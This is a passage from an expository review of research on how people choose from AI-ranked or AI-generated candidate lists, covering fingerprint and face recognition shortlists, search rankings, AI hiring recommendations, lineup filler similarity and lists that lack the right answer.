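Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the order of a list affects fingerprint examiners' decisions. As part of their normal casework, 23 examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 prints each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. When a list contained the matching print, the researchers placed it at or near the top or bottom.

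The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely at the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, add that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The score displayed with the matching print made no difference.

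The false identifications may have clustered at the top of the list because of the prints' position or because of their similarity to the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim describe moving the matching print within the list. If the other prints stayed in the system's order, those near the top were also the most similar to the crime-scene print, and examiners would have made more mistakes on them in any position. But Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, say the experiment randomized the order of all the results, which would leave position as the explanation. They also report that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

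The effect on misses doesn't have this ambiguity, because the researchers controlled the matching print's position in the list. Misses are also the more common kind of error. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) cites an FBI study in which examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints and wrongly identified 0.1% of non-matching ones.

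### Why position changed misses in only one study

Witnesses missed the culprit equally often wherever he stood in the row, but examiners' misses depended on where the match was. The two tasks differ in at least three ways that could explain this, but neither study assigned people to different versions of those features, so the explanations are conjecture.

The first difference is length. A witness can look at six faces in a few seconds, but an examiner with 15 prints to compare has many more chances to tire or stop early.

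The time spent on each candidate may also matter. Comparing two fingerprints means checking many small details, so a hurried examiner can overlook a match. Position had a stronger effect in short comparisons, which supports this idea. But examiners chose how long to spend, so they may have been quick because they had already dismissed a print based on its rank.

The third difference is what people know about the order. The witnesses had no reason to think that the first face was the most likely culprit, but fingerprint examiners learn from experience that most matches come first. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of matches are at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. In a list of 15, the other 5% would be spread over 14 places, or about 0.4% each. An examiner who checked only the first print would skip 14 of 15 comparisons and still find 95% of the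 matches on the lists. That might be a reasonable use of time in a minor case, but it would defeat the purpose of showing a list.

Knowing how a list is ordered seems to matter most of the three, because it gives people a reason to neglect the lower candidates, while length and time pressure make neglect more tempting. An experiment could test this by giving examiners the same lists and telling only half the examiners that the order is random.

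### Search results in the wrong order

Researchers can also test the effect of order by secretly rearranging search results, which users expect to be ranked from best to worst. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, tracked students' eye movements as they searched. Some saw Google's first ten results in reverse, and others saw the first two swapped. The students strongly favored results in higher positions, even when the summaries there were less relevant. They examined the altered results more closely but were still less successful in their searches.

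The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) reports that 22 students were given ten questions each, and that the first link still got the most clicks when the researchers changed the order of the links. The experiment had only about seven students per condition, too few for a precise estimate of the effect. A later eye-tracking study revisited the experiment and gave its result in its title, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

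In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied where the result people needed appeared on the page. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website. These misses resemble those of the fingerprint examiners, and both groups had reason to expect the answer near the top.

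A search result's position may affect whether people open it more than whether they trust it. In three experiments, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found that the odds of a click on an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the page. At that rate, people who click a result 50% of the time when it is first would click it 46% of the time when it is second and 33% when it is fifth. But participants' trustworthiness ratings did not vary with rank.

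People respond to quality as well as position. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) analyzed clicks on recommendations that a digital library had shuffled at random. Higher positions drew more clicks, but placing the most relevant item in a position raised that position's click rate by an average of 29%. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2017) compared clicks with people's judgments of relevance and reached a similar conclusion, calling clicks "informative but biased".

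A click is a weak substitute for a final choice, because a searcher who opens a bad page can go back and try another. So these experiments are better evidence of which candidates people examine than of which one they would accept.

### "Same person" and "different people"

Some systems go beyond ranking and state a conclusion. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of difficult face photographs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched. The results cover the 343 volunteers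 who correctly judged two additional pairs of celebrity faces.

| Label | Matching pairs judged the same | Non-matching pairs judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Howard and colleagues found no clear sign that labels made people worse at telling matching from non-matching pairs, as would be expected if labels draw attention away from the faces, which earlier researchers had suggested. Estimated discriminability (d′) was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the confidence intervals overlapped. The labels did change the threshold for calling two faces the same, which was lower after "same person" than after "different people". They had nearly the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers distrusted other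 people's ability to identify faces than distrusted computers'.

Real labels would be right more often than these. The table allows a rough estimate of their effect, assuming that people would react to them in the same way and that half of all pairs match. With a correct label, volunteers judged 72% of matching pairs and 83% of non-matching pairs correctly, an average of 77.5%. The average was 70.5% with a wrong label and 75.5% without labels, so labels would improve accuracy if they were right more than about 71% of the time. If labels were right 90% of the time, people would reach only about 77% accuracy, while someone who accepted every label would reach 90%. In practice, people would probably learn to rely more on a system that was usually right, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

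### Numerical scores

Scores had a weaker effect than these verdicts in the experiment by Stewart and Kukucka. Their 149 online participants compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidate faces, none of which was his. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which they presented as the output of a recognition system. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber (4.2 on average, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two). But when they named a culprit, they chose the three about equally often (34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of picks).

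This agrees with the finding that scores did not influence fingerprint examiners, but only 110 people picked anyone. In a larger sample, the candidate with the top score could have drawn anywhere from about 26% to 43% of picks, so a moderate effect remains possible. That candidate was always listed first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of score from that of position. And because every list lacked the right answer, the experiment can't show whether accurate scores would help people find it.

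In a second task, the same participants read a short fact about each candidate instead of a score. The candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes received 51% of the picks, compared with 26% for one who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime and 23% for one who had served in the Coast Guard. A line of text may influence people more than a number. Stewart and Kukucka caution that this task used Black faces and the other used White faces, while most participants were White, so the difference between the tasks may have another cause.

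### Recommended job applicants

People deferred to the AI most when the candidates were about equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and select three applicants to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers had tested the résumés to make sure these four were similarly qualified. The fifth applicant was unqualified and was included to hide the study's purpose. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

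The researchers simulated an AI's recommendations and controlled its racial preference. Participants favored neither group when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI had a moderate preference, based on the measured bias of real language models, participants' choices closely followed its recommendations, whichever group it favored. When the AI recommended only applicants from one group, participants favored that group up to 90% of the time.

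When four applicants are similar, following the AI does no harm in any single case, and a participant with no preference has little reason to overrule it. This result therefore doesn't mean that people would accept 90% of bad recommendations. The harm appears only across many decisions, as one group keeps losing when applicants are similar. No reviewer can see this from a single shortlist, so an organization would have to check its overall results.

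Some participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed its bias under certain conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task increased the selection of applicants who did not fit common stereotypes by 13%. According to the University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, people followed the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

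When an AI recommends an option, the person still has to make a selection. Some labeling tools fill in the answer and ask the person to confirm it, which makes agreeing even easier.

### Ranking or shuffling

A ranking from a good AI contains useful information, and shuffling the list removes it. In FBI validation studies described in *Next Generation Identification system*, the score gap between the first and second fingerprint candidates was the best indicator of whether the first was the true match. But a ranking also gives people a reason to accept the first candidate and neglect the others, even when the AI is wrong.

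The break-even rule can be adapted to compare the two displays. Ranking should make people keep more of the AI's right first picks and rescue fewer right answers from further down. It gives better accuracy if

*a* × (increase in *s*) > (*c* − *a*) × (decrease in *r*),

where, as before, *a* is the AI's first-pick accuracy, *c* is coverage, *s* is how often people keep a right first pick, and *r* is how often they find a right answer that the AI placed lower. Suppose coverage is 90%, and ranking raises *s* from 85% to 95% but lowers *r* from 60% to 40%. The table shows what happens with a strong and a weak AI, in percent of all cases.

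| AI's first pick right | Display | Right first picks kept | Right answers rescued | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Ranked | 66.5 | 8 | 74.5 |
| 70 | Shuffled | 59.5 | 12 | 71.5 |
| 50 | Ranked | 47.5 | 16 | 63.5 |
| 50 | Shuffled | 42.5 | 24 | 66.5 |

With these numbers, the displays are equally good when the AI's first pick is right in 60% of cases. The figures for *s* and *r* are invented, and none of the experiments above measured both values on ranked and shuffled versions of the same lists. A designer would have to measure them for the specific task.

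Ranking is better than shuffling for long lists when people are unlikely to examine every candidate. Suppose an examiner checks only the first five prints on lists of 15 that contain the match. If the system ranks the match first 95% of the time, the match will be among those five at least 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the lists are shuffled. Shuffling is safer for a list of three or four candidates that people will examine in full, particularly when the AI's scores are so close that its order means little.

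Shuffling also makes sense when a person's main job is catching the AI's mistakes. Donahue and colleagues showed that a person who is fully anchored on the AI's ranking can only lower its accuracy. Hiding the ranking removes one cause of anchoring. Shuffling also makes people's choices more useful for judging the AI. If reviewers usually accept the first candidate because it comes first, their choices will make the AI's ranking look better than it is. A random order that differs between reviewers prevents this, and comparing their answers can show how much position matters.

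When a list lacks the right answer, whatever the AI ranks first is wrong, and the fingerprint experiment suggests that false identifications will be concentrated at the top of the list. It doesn't show that shuffling would reduce them, because people might make just as many mistakes but spread them over the list. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police are considering whether to remove scores and shuffle the candidates, but they call for more research first. The case for removing scores is weaker than the case for shuffling, because Dror and Wertheim found an effect of position but none of scores.

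### Compromises

A system can show the candidates in random order, record the person's choice, and only then reveal the ranks and scores. The person may then change the choice, but the system records both choices. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for face recognition if agencies don't want to hide scores altogether. They concede that it wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but it would show when someone changed their mind after seeing the ranks and scores.

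Recording a choice before seeing the AI's suggestions protects people's independence, but it takes more time and may lead them to cling to that choice and reject useful advice. McDuff and colleagues suspected that doctors passed over good suggestions from the AI partly because they had already written down their own diagnoses. The procedure is most attractive when the person is at least as accurate as the AI, and becomes less so as the AI's advantage grows.

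Another option is to keep the person's judgment and the AI's separate and have someone else combine them. Howard and colleagues suggest this for forensic examiners, who may have weeks or months for a comparison, and cite evidence that combining independent decisions improves accuracy. It would be harder at a border crossing, where officers have only seconds. A less demanding version is to give a second reviewer the candidates without the first reviewer's choice or the AI's scores. The Dutch police already have further examiners check a possible fingerprint match without knowing their colleagues' conclusions.

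A system can also randomize the order only slightly. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes FairPairs, a method that randomly swaps neighboring search results. The best results stay near the top, so users lose little, and the swaps show whether people prefer one result to its neighbor when position favors neither. This helps an organization check the AI's ranking, but it does little for a reviewer who never looks beyond the first few candidates, because a right answer in tenth place would move up to ninth at best.

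## How similar the candidates should be

Many AI systems select candidates by how closely they match a target. A face recognition search, for example, returns the photographs in a database that most resemble the one an examiner submits. The wrong people on the list are therefore the ones in the database who are hardest to rule out.

The problem gets worse as the pool grows. Suppose the system scores each photograph for resemblance, the scores of wrong people follow a bell curve, and the right person scores 5 standard deviations above the wrong people's average. The table shows the expected score of the highest-scoring wrong person.

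| Photographs in the database | Closest wrong person | Gap to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

A passport officer who checks an applicant against millions of photographs has a harder choice than you'd expect from the length of the shortlist. Some candidates will still be easy to dismiss, because faces that an algorithm scores as similar don't always look similar to people.

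Police face a related question when they choose fillers for a lineup. They can choose people who resemble the suspect, or people who fit the witness's description of the culprit but may otherwise look different. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as a third of American police departments try to make the fillers look as much like the suspect as possible.

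### Filler siphoning

Fillers draw some mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect, an effect psychologists call filler siphoning. They also draw picks away from a guilty suspect, but fewer, because he matches the witness's memory better. Some researchers use this difference to explain why lineups work better than showups, in which the police show the witness only the suspect.

*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation with a computer model of a witness. The model represents a face as 100 numbers, one per feature. The simulated witness stores each of the culprit's features correctly with a set probability (30% in the main runs) and otherwise stores a random value. It compares every face with this memory and picks the best match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

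Siphoning did occur in the simulations, but its effect was small. When the fillers and the innocent suspect shared 30% of the culprit's features, lineups were no better than showups. At 75%, lineups were somewhat better, but six or twelve people gave no more benefit than three. Wetmore and colleagues then fitted the model to the results of an earlier experiment:

| Procedure | Culprit present: picked him | Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | Culprit absent: picked anyone |
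|---|---|---|---|
| Showup | 59.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Lineup | 73.3% | 19.6% | 61.7% |

The model matched the lineup results closely, but it predicted that only 11% of showup witnesses would pick the innocent suspect, far below the actual 41%. Siphoning was too weak to explain the difference. Letting the threshold vary between witnesses improved the fit, but only because the model then predicted less accurate choices in showups.

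Siphoning doesn't help on an AI shortlist, because every wrong pick counts as an error. The last column counts errors this way, and the lineup did worse than the showup. When the right answer is on the list, similar candidates can only draw picks away from it.

### Diagnostic feature detection

Another theory, the diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis, holds that fillers improve the witness's judgment because seeing faces side by side helps people notice which features are useless. If every man in a lineup has a beard, the beard can't identify the culprit, so the witness can ignore it and concentrate on the eyes or nose.

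*Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the theory with a model of three features: eyes, nose and mouth. A feature that matches the culprit's produces a memory signal with an average of 1 and a variance of 1.5, while one that doesn't match produces a signal with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The witness adds up the three signals for each face.

If the fillers share the culprit's eyes and nose, his total averages 3 and theirs averages 2, with variances of 4.5 and 4. Discriminability is the difference between the averages divided by the square root of the average variance, which here is 1 ÷ √4.25 = 0.5. Ignoring the eyes and nose removes their noise and raises the witness's discriminability to 1 ÷ √1.25 = 0.9.

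| Features that differ | Discriminability using all three | Discriminability ignoring shared features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A witness who ignores the features that lineup members share recovers some of the accuracy lost to similarity, but is still most accurate when all three features differ. This supports the older idea of propitious heterogeneity, that fillers should fit the witness's description but vary in other ways. By analogy, a reviewer comparing four patches could benefit from a display that highlights the lines that differ, although it can't help much if those differences are trivial.

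### Experiments with similar faces

Carlson and colleagues tested the model on 100 students, using computer-drawn faces. The students saw a face for one second, did a word puzzle for a minute, and then looked for the face in a lineup of six. The faces in a lineup differed in one, two or three features. The last column is the average of correct picks and correct rejections.

| Features that differed | Face present: picked it | Face absent: picked any face | Correct overall |
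|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 72% | 46.5% |
| Two | 76% | 35% | 70.5% |
| Three | 73% | 19% | 77.0% |

Near-identical faces reduced accuracy mainly when the right face was absent. Carlson and colleagues found no significant difference in discriminability between lineups whose faces varied in two features and lineups whose faces varied in three. However, they divided the number of wrong picks by six to estimate how often witnesses would choose an innocent suspect. That division makes no sense for an AI list, and without it, varying the third feature was a clear improvement.

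In their second experiment, 1,965 people watched a film of a man snatching a purse. When the fillers fit a description of the thief, 57% to 58% of participants identified him. When the researchers' assistants had chosen fillers to resemble his photograph, only 38% did. Participants rejected lineups without the thief about equally often under both methods. The experiment used only one thief and one set of fillers matched to his photograph, so the difference may be larger or smaller with other faces.

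Colloff and colleagues chose lineup fillers from faces that fit the description, picking those that otherwise looked least like the suspect. In their model, a face has 20 features with five possible settings each. A filler matches the five features in the description and, by chance, three of the other 15. The culprit matches all 20, so the gap between them is (20 − 8) ÷ √20, or 2.7 standard deviations. If an AI search returned lookalikes that matched 14 features, the gap would fall to 1.3.

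Their first experiment, with 10,559 participants, supported the model. The least similar fillers raised correct identifications by about 10% and had no measurable effect on how often people picked the innocent suspect.

The second experiment, with 9,173 participants, was closer to an AI search because the researchers chose fillers by their resemblance to the culprit even for lineups without him. This time dissimilar fillers increased picks of both guilty and innocent suspects, and participants were worse at telling the two apart than they were with similar fillers. The innocent suspect stood out because he looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did. This is less likely on an AI list, where the same rule selects every candidate, but one close lookalike among several poor matches could still attract wrong picks.

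### A prediction that failed

In *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, McKinley and Peterson (2023) also expected dissimilar fillers to help. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They measured 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes, on each face in 82,028 mugshots from Florida. From these measurements and estimates of age and race, they calculated how different any two faces were. Fillers always matched the suspect's sex, race and age group.

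The 406 participants each saw 24 lineups at four levels of similarity. At the highest level, the fillers were the five faces most similar to the suspect's, much as in a face recognition search. The last column again shows the average of correct picks and correct rejections.

| Similarity | Culprit present: picked him | Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | Culprit absent: picked anyone | Correct overall |
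|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73.5% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
| Medium-high | 76.8% | 4.8% | 29.8% | 73.5% |
| Medium-low | 75.9% | 6.0% | 32.4% | 71.7% |
| Low | 80.0% | 7.8% | 26.0% | 77.0% |

Low similarity did not improve discriminability between guilty and innocent suspects, the usual lineup measure. Discriminability was numerically highest with the most similar fillers, although the planned tests looked only for an advantage from low similarity. McKinley and Peterson suspect that their low-similarity lineups were unfair. The innocent suspect received 30% of the picks from culprit-absent lineups, when a fair share would be one in six. Suspects drawn at random tend to have typical faces, and the faces least like a typical face are unusual, so the suspect may have stood out from the fillers.

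When the same data are scored as choices from an AI shortlist, low similarity does best. It produced the most right picks and the fewest wrong ones. Overall, it scored almost 5 points higher than high similarity, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if every choice is treated as independent. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt the advice to police than to doubt the case for variety on AI lists. It used the same photograph for learning and testing, which makes recognition easier than it would be with a new picture.

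### Where the dispute stands

Researchers agree that a lineup is too hard when the fillers (the people in it other than the suspect) look almost identical to the suspect, and unfair when the suspect stands out, but they have not settled on the best level of similarity. *Modeling face similarity in police lineups* (Shen, Colloff and colleagues, 2022) argues for fillers who fit the description but otherwise look as different from the suspect as possible. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that most studies favor dissimilar fillers over very similar ones, but that the best level remains an open question.

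How people use shared features is also uncertain. Pennekamp and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 100 students as they each looked for familiar faces in 12 lineups. In nine of the lineups, the researchers had pasted the right person's eyes, nose or mouth onto all the other faces. Students were more accurate with these lineups than with the other three. The three-feature model predicts the opposite, because giving everyone one of the right person's features leaves fewer differences to go by. Students also did not look less at the shared feature, though they may still have discounted it.

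The editing may explain the higher accuracy. The right person kept his own nose while the fillers had someone else's, so his face may have looked more natural. Every lineup also contained the right person, and students had to choose someone, so the experiment can't show how shared features affect wrong picks when the right answer isn't on the list.

Shen and colleagues favor the ensemble model, in which witnesses compare the strongest match with the average of the faces shown. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* points out that this model predicts better discrimination when the faces produce more strongly correlated signals. Similar candidates may therefore help, because errors common to all the faces cancel out, but similarity also shrinks the real differences between the faces. Which effect is larger depends on what the candidates have in common.

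Even if dissimilar candidates are easier to choose from, an AI can't always provide them safely. Police keep the suspect in the lineup and choose the others around him. In a face recognition search, nobody knows which candidate is right, so removing close lookalikes may remove the right person too. For such searches, helping the examiner compare faces is safer than making the list more varied. An AI that writes its own candidates can vary them more freely by using different approaches to the same task.

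### How much variety is worth

A simple model can estimate the value of variety when candidates vary in quality, as drafts and patches do. Quality has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between candidates, where ρ is 0 for unrelated candidates and 1 for equally good copies. A reader judges each candidate with an independent error of standard deviation τ and picks the one that seems best.

1. Part of the quality is common to the whole list, for example because the AI misunderstood the request. This part can't affect the choice. The variance that remains is s² = (1 − ρ)σ².
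2. The reader's impressions combine these differences with error, so they have a variance of s² + τ².
3. The best impression among k candidates exceeds the average by mₖ × √(s² + τ²), where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.
4. On average, only a fraction s² ÷ (s² + τ²) of that lead is real quality. The rest is error in the candidate's favor.

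Multiplying the last two expressions gives the expected gain over a random candidate:

gain = mₖ × s² ÷ √(s² + τ²).

The table shows the gain for four candidates when σ = 1.

| Correlation (ρ) | Perfect reader (τ = 0) | Reader with errors (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Similarity between candidates reduces the gain proportionally more for a reader who makes errors than for a perfect reader. As the correlation ρ between candidates rises from 0 to 0.8, the perfect reader loses just over half of the gain, and the reader who makes errors loses about three-quarters. Adding candidates compensates poorly for this loss. With τ = 1, two uncorrelated candidates give a gain of 0.40, while sixteen with a correlation of 0.8 give only 0.32.

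Asking for different approaches can also leave the reader with a worse result. This happens if it lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0 but reduces average quality by more than 0.54 (0.73 − 0.19). Filtering responses with a reward model may raise average quality but make the candidates more alike.

A wrong pick does matter less when the candidates are near-duplicates. With four unrelated candidates, the best one is 1.03 better than a random one, but with a correlation of 0.8 it is only 0.46 better. Readers make more mistakes among similar candidates, but each mistake is smaller, so the average shortfall from the best candidate is nearly the same (0.30 and 0.27). This holds for drafts of similar quality but not for faces, because picking someone who looks like the right person is as wrong as picking anyone else.

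The formula also assumes that the reader's errors are independent. If their correlation is r, τ² becomes (1 − r)τ², because an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one looks best. With ρ and r both at 0.8, the gain is 0.33 instead of 0.19. This is the advantage of similarity in the ensemble model. Ideally, candidates would differ in substance but share a format that makes them easy to compare, such as patches with the same kind of explanation and results from the same tests.

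### Near-copies and divided votes

Adding an inferior near-copy of one candidate can make the original more popular, which is called an attraction effect. Suppose patch A runs fast but adds 200 lines, patch B runs slowly but adds only 20, and reviewers divide evenly between them. The AI then adds a third patch that also adds 200 lines and is a little slower than A, though still faster than B. This patch is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. If A's share now rises from 50% to 60%, the increase is an attraction effect.

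Adding a copy of equal quality can take votes from the original, which is called the similarity effect. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the AI adds a second version of A that is just as good. A's supporters may split evenly between the two versions, giving each 30% and leaving B with the most votes. This does little harm when one reviewer chooses and both versions work, but it can mislead an organization that counts several reviewers' votes or uses them to compare methods.

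The attraction effect is well known but does not appear reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto reported it in 1982 for products described by a few attributes. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that it usually disappeared when people tasted a product or saw a photograph instead of reading numbers. Yang and Lynn reported the same year that most of their many attempts to produce it had failed. Huber and his coauthors replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that the copy is inferior and don't already have a strong preference. If so, the effect should be more likely when a display rates each patch on speed and length than when reviewers just read the code.

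Researchers have found the similarity effect with both consumer products and simple shapes, but its strength varies between tasks and people. People who show it strongly tend to show a weaker attraction effect. A designer therefore can't reliably predict how much adding a near-copy of a candidate will raise or lower the chance that people choose the original.

Grouping near-identical candidates and showing one from each group avoids most of the problem. The system could also report how many attempts led to each answer, but the most common answer may be wrong, as with majority votes.

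### Building a list for its best member

If the person will use only one candidate, the list with the best candidates on average may not be the best list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with someone who wants a romance movie with probability 70% and an action movie with probability 30%. A movie of the wrong genre is worth nothing to them, and the value of one of the right genre follows an exponential distribution, here with an average of 1.

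In a list of ten romances, the average movie is worth 0.70 and the best is worth 2.05. Replacing three of the romances with action movies lowers the average to 0.58 but raises the best to 2.37. The best improves because an action movie covers a possibility that the romances don't, whereas a tenth romance adds little to the first nine.

The same reasoning applies to a bug with two possible causes. Suppose the likelier cause has a probability of 70%, and a patch aimed at the true cause works half the time, independently of the others. Each patch for the likelier cause then has a 35% chance of working, and each patch for the other cause has a 15% chance. Four patches for the likelier cause include a working one 66% of the time. Replacing one of them with a patch for the other cause raises coverage to 76%, even though the replacement is less likely to work.

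The best mix depends on how candidates' values are spread. If values have a ceiling, extra candidates of the more likely kind soon stop helping, and the list should be closer to an even split. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, the list should include more of the more likely kind. Peng and colleagues assume that the user recognizes the best item, so the benefit will be smaller for a user who sometimes fails to do so.

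Hiring raises the same issue when an AI selects applicants for interview. Xu and Zhang's *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* distinguishes selection, in which the AI's choice is final, from screening, in which people choose from the AI's list. It compares two applicants whose future performance the AI can only estimate. Alice's expected score is 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Bob is equally likely to come from a weak group averaging 3 or a strong group averaging 6, so his expected score is 4.5.

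An AI that selects by average quality selects Alice. But suppose interviewers identify and reject anyone below 4.5. Among the outcomes that pass, Alice's average is 5.5 and Bob's is 6.1. A screening algorithm can take a chance on Bob because, if he turns out to be below 4.5, only an interview is wasted.

This comparison ignores how often each applicant passes, which is about 69% of the time for Alice and 50% for Bob. Xu and Zhang justify this by assuming that interviews are cheap. Alice is the better choice if there is only one place. With four places and an interviewer who always finds the best applicant, four independent applicants like Bob give an expected score of about 6.4, compared with 6.0 for four like Alice.

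Xu and Zhang adapted a hiring algorithm designed to limit bias so that it would screen applicants instead of selecting them. According to the University of Florida's *To hire the right job candidate*, the new version cut interviewing costs by 11% while meeting its goals for quality and fairness in a test on data from almost 8,000 employees of a large company. In their theoretical model, Xu and Zhang assume that interviewers make the best possible choice from the list. The case for risky applicants weakens as interviewers become less accurate. For example, an interviewer who chose at random would get an average score of 4.5 from a list of applicants like Bob and 5 from a list of applicants like Alice.

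## Lists that may lack the right answer

Sometimes every candidate on an AI's shortlist is wrong. All of its suggested patches may fail, or the person an examiner is looking for may not be in the database. People should then reject the whole list, but they often pick a candidate instead.

### Why people pick a wrong candidate

Kaesler and colleagues, in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, showed 141 people a short video of a woman and then six photographs of other women. The instructions followed US Department of Justice guidelines, and people could choose a black silhouette to say the woman wasn't there. Even so, 80 participants (57%) picked one of the photographs.

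One explanation is that people compare the candidates with each other and take the best, even if it isn't good. Psychologists call this a relative judgment, as opposed to an absolute judgment, in which a candidate has to be good enough by itself. A system that always fills its list gives people something to pick every time. The Italian police's face recognition system, for example, returns 50 faces for every search, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). Other systems return only faces that pass a similarity threshold, so a search can produce an empty list. Engineers test such systems partly by measuring how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns any candidates. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (2026) uses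 this measure.

People can also pick too often when they judge each option on its own instead of comparing them. The middling reviewer in the first section accepts 16% of faulty patches when judging them one by one. If that reviewer sees four faulty patches, the chance that at least one seems acceptable is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With eight, it is 75%. To bring the chance for four patches back down to 16%, the reviewer would have to raise the threshold from 1.0 to about 1.7, and only 41% of working patches would then pass, down from 69%.

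*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports an experiment on adding candidates that are certainly wrong. People acting as fingerprint examiners answered "no match" 52% of the time when they had only a suspect's print to compare, and significantly less often when the researchers added prints from other people. Matches to the suspect's print also fell from 48% to 27% of answers, so participants must have picked an added print at least a fifth of the time. They were no better or worse at telling matching sets from non-matching ones when the extra prints were included.

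A "none of these" option lets people reject a list that lacks the right answer, but they can also use it to reject a list that contains it, and the option doesn't make them better at telling right candidates from wrong ones. How often they use it depends partly on what they expect. In the experiment by Winter and colleagues, for example, people rejected fewer lineups after hearing that the culprit was probably present.

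### Passport photographs and face recognition

Governments use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, and an officer checks the most similar faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reported the first test of how well people do this with lists from a real passport database.

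Researchers used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half the lists, they replaced the face the software scored as least similar with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, this photograph was taken almost ten years before the current one on average. The researchers put the faces in random order and did not tell participants how many lists contained a match. Participants could pick a face or answer that the applicant wasn't in the list.

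In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0% for children. In an older experiment with ten photographs taken within minutes of each other, people were right 70% of the time. White and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the longer gap between photographs in the newer experiment. But aging can't explain the errors on lists without a match, which they attribute to the software's ability to find lookalikes in a huge database.

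The second experiment compared three groups on 180 lists each, with 18 seconds per list. The passport review staff checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work. The examiners were specialists who investigated suspected fraud. Towler, Dunn and colleagues later gave the same test to seven super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces (*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 2023).

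| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Super-recognizers | 7 | 76% |

Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, more than the students or the review staff, but would have caught no fraud. Studies should therefore report right picks and correct rejections separately, as well as the overall score. White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark scores to estimate the whole system's accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because the people's 50% combines right picks with correct rejections, while benchmark scores for finding a match measure only coverage.

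### What examiners do better

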